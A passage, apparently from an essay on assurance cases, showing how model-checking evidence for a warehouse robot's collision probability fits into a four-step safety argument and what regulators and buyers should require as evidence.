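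1. In the model, the policy collides with probability 0.0194. The evidence is the checker's output, ideally with a certificate.
2. The robot runs this policy. The evidence is the hash and a test that compares the robot's action probabilities with those in the analysis.
3. The real probability exceeds the model's by less than 0.0106. The evidence has to come from validation.
4. The conditions of use will continue to hold. The evidence is the site's rules and the monitoring plan.

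Model checking supports only the first step of the argument. Suppose the assessors put the chance of an error at 0.1% for step 1, 1% for step 2, 20% for step 3 and 2% for step 4. They can then be at least 76.9% confident in the whole argument. A perfect calculation would raise this to 77.0%, while halving the doubt about step 3 would raise it to 86.9%. A team with a spare month should therefore use it to reduce the doubt about step 3 by working in the warehouse.

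The same reasoning applies to laws. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark proposes banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, just as the law bans the sale of drugs without them. But the figures for drugs come from trials on patients. If a law required only a number, developers could comply by submitting the output of any model, so the law would also have to specify what evidence they need for the third step.

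Ammann notes that a regulator who accepts a supplier's safety case needs good reason to believe that the proof concerns the system in question. A buyer needs the same assurance. The contract can require the supplier to deliver the PRISM file, the property, the weights and the completed template, and to repeat the analysis after every change listed under "Expires". A buyer with logs from its own warehouse can then replace the 0.01 and the 0.02 with rates from those logs and rerun the checker, which takes seconds for a model of this size.
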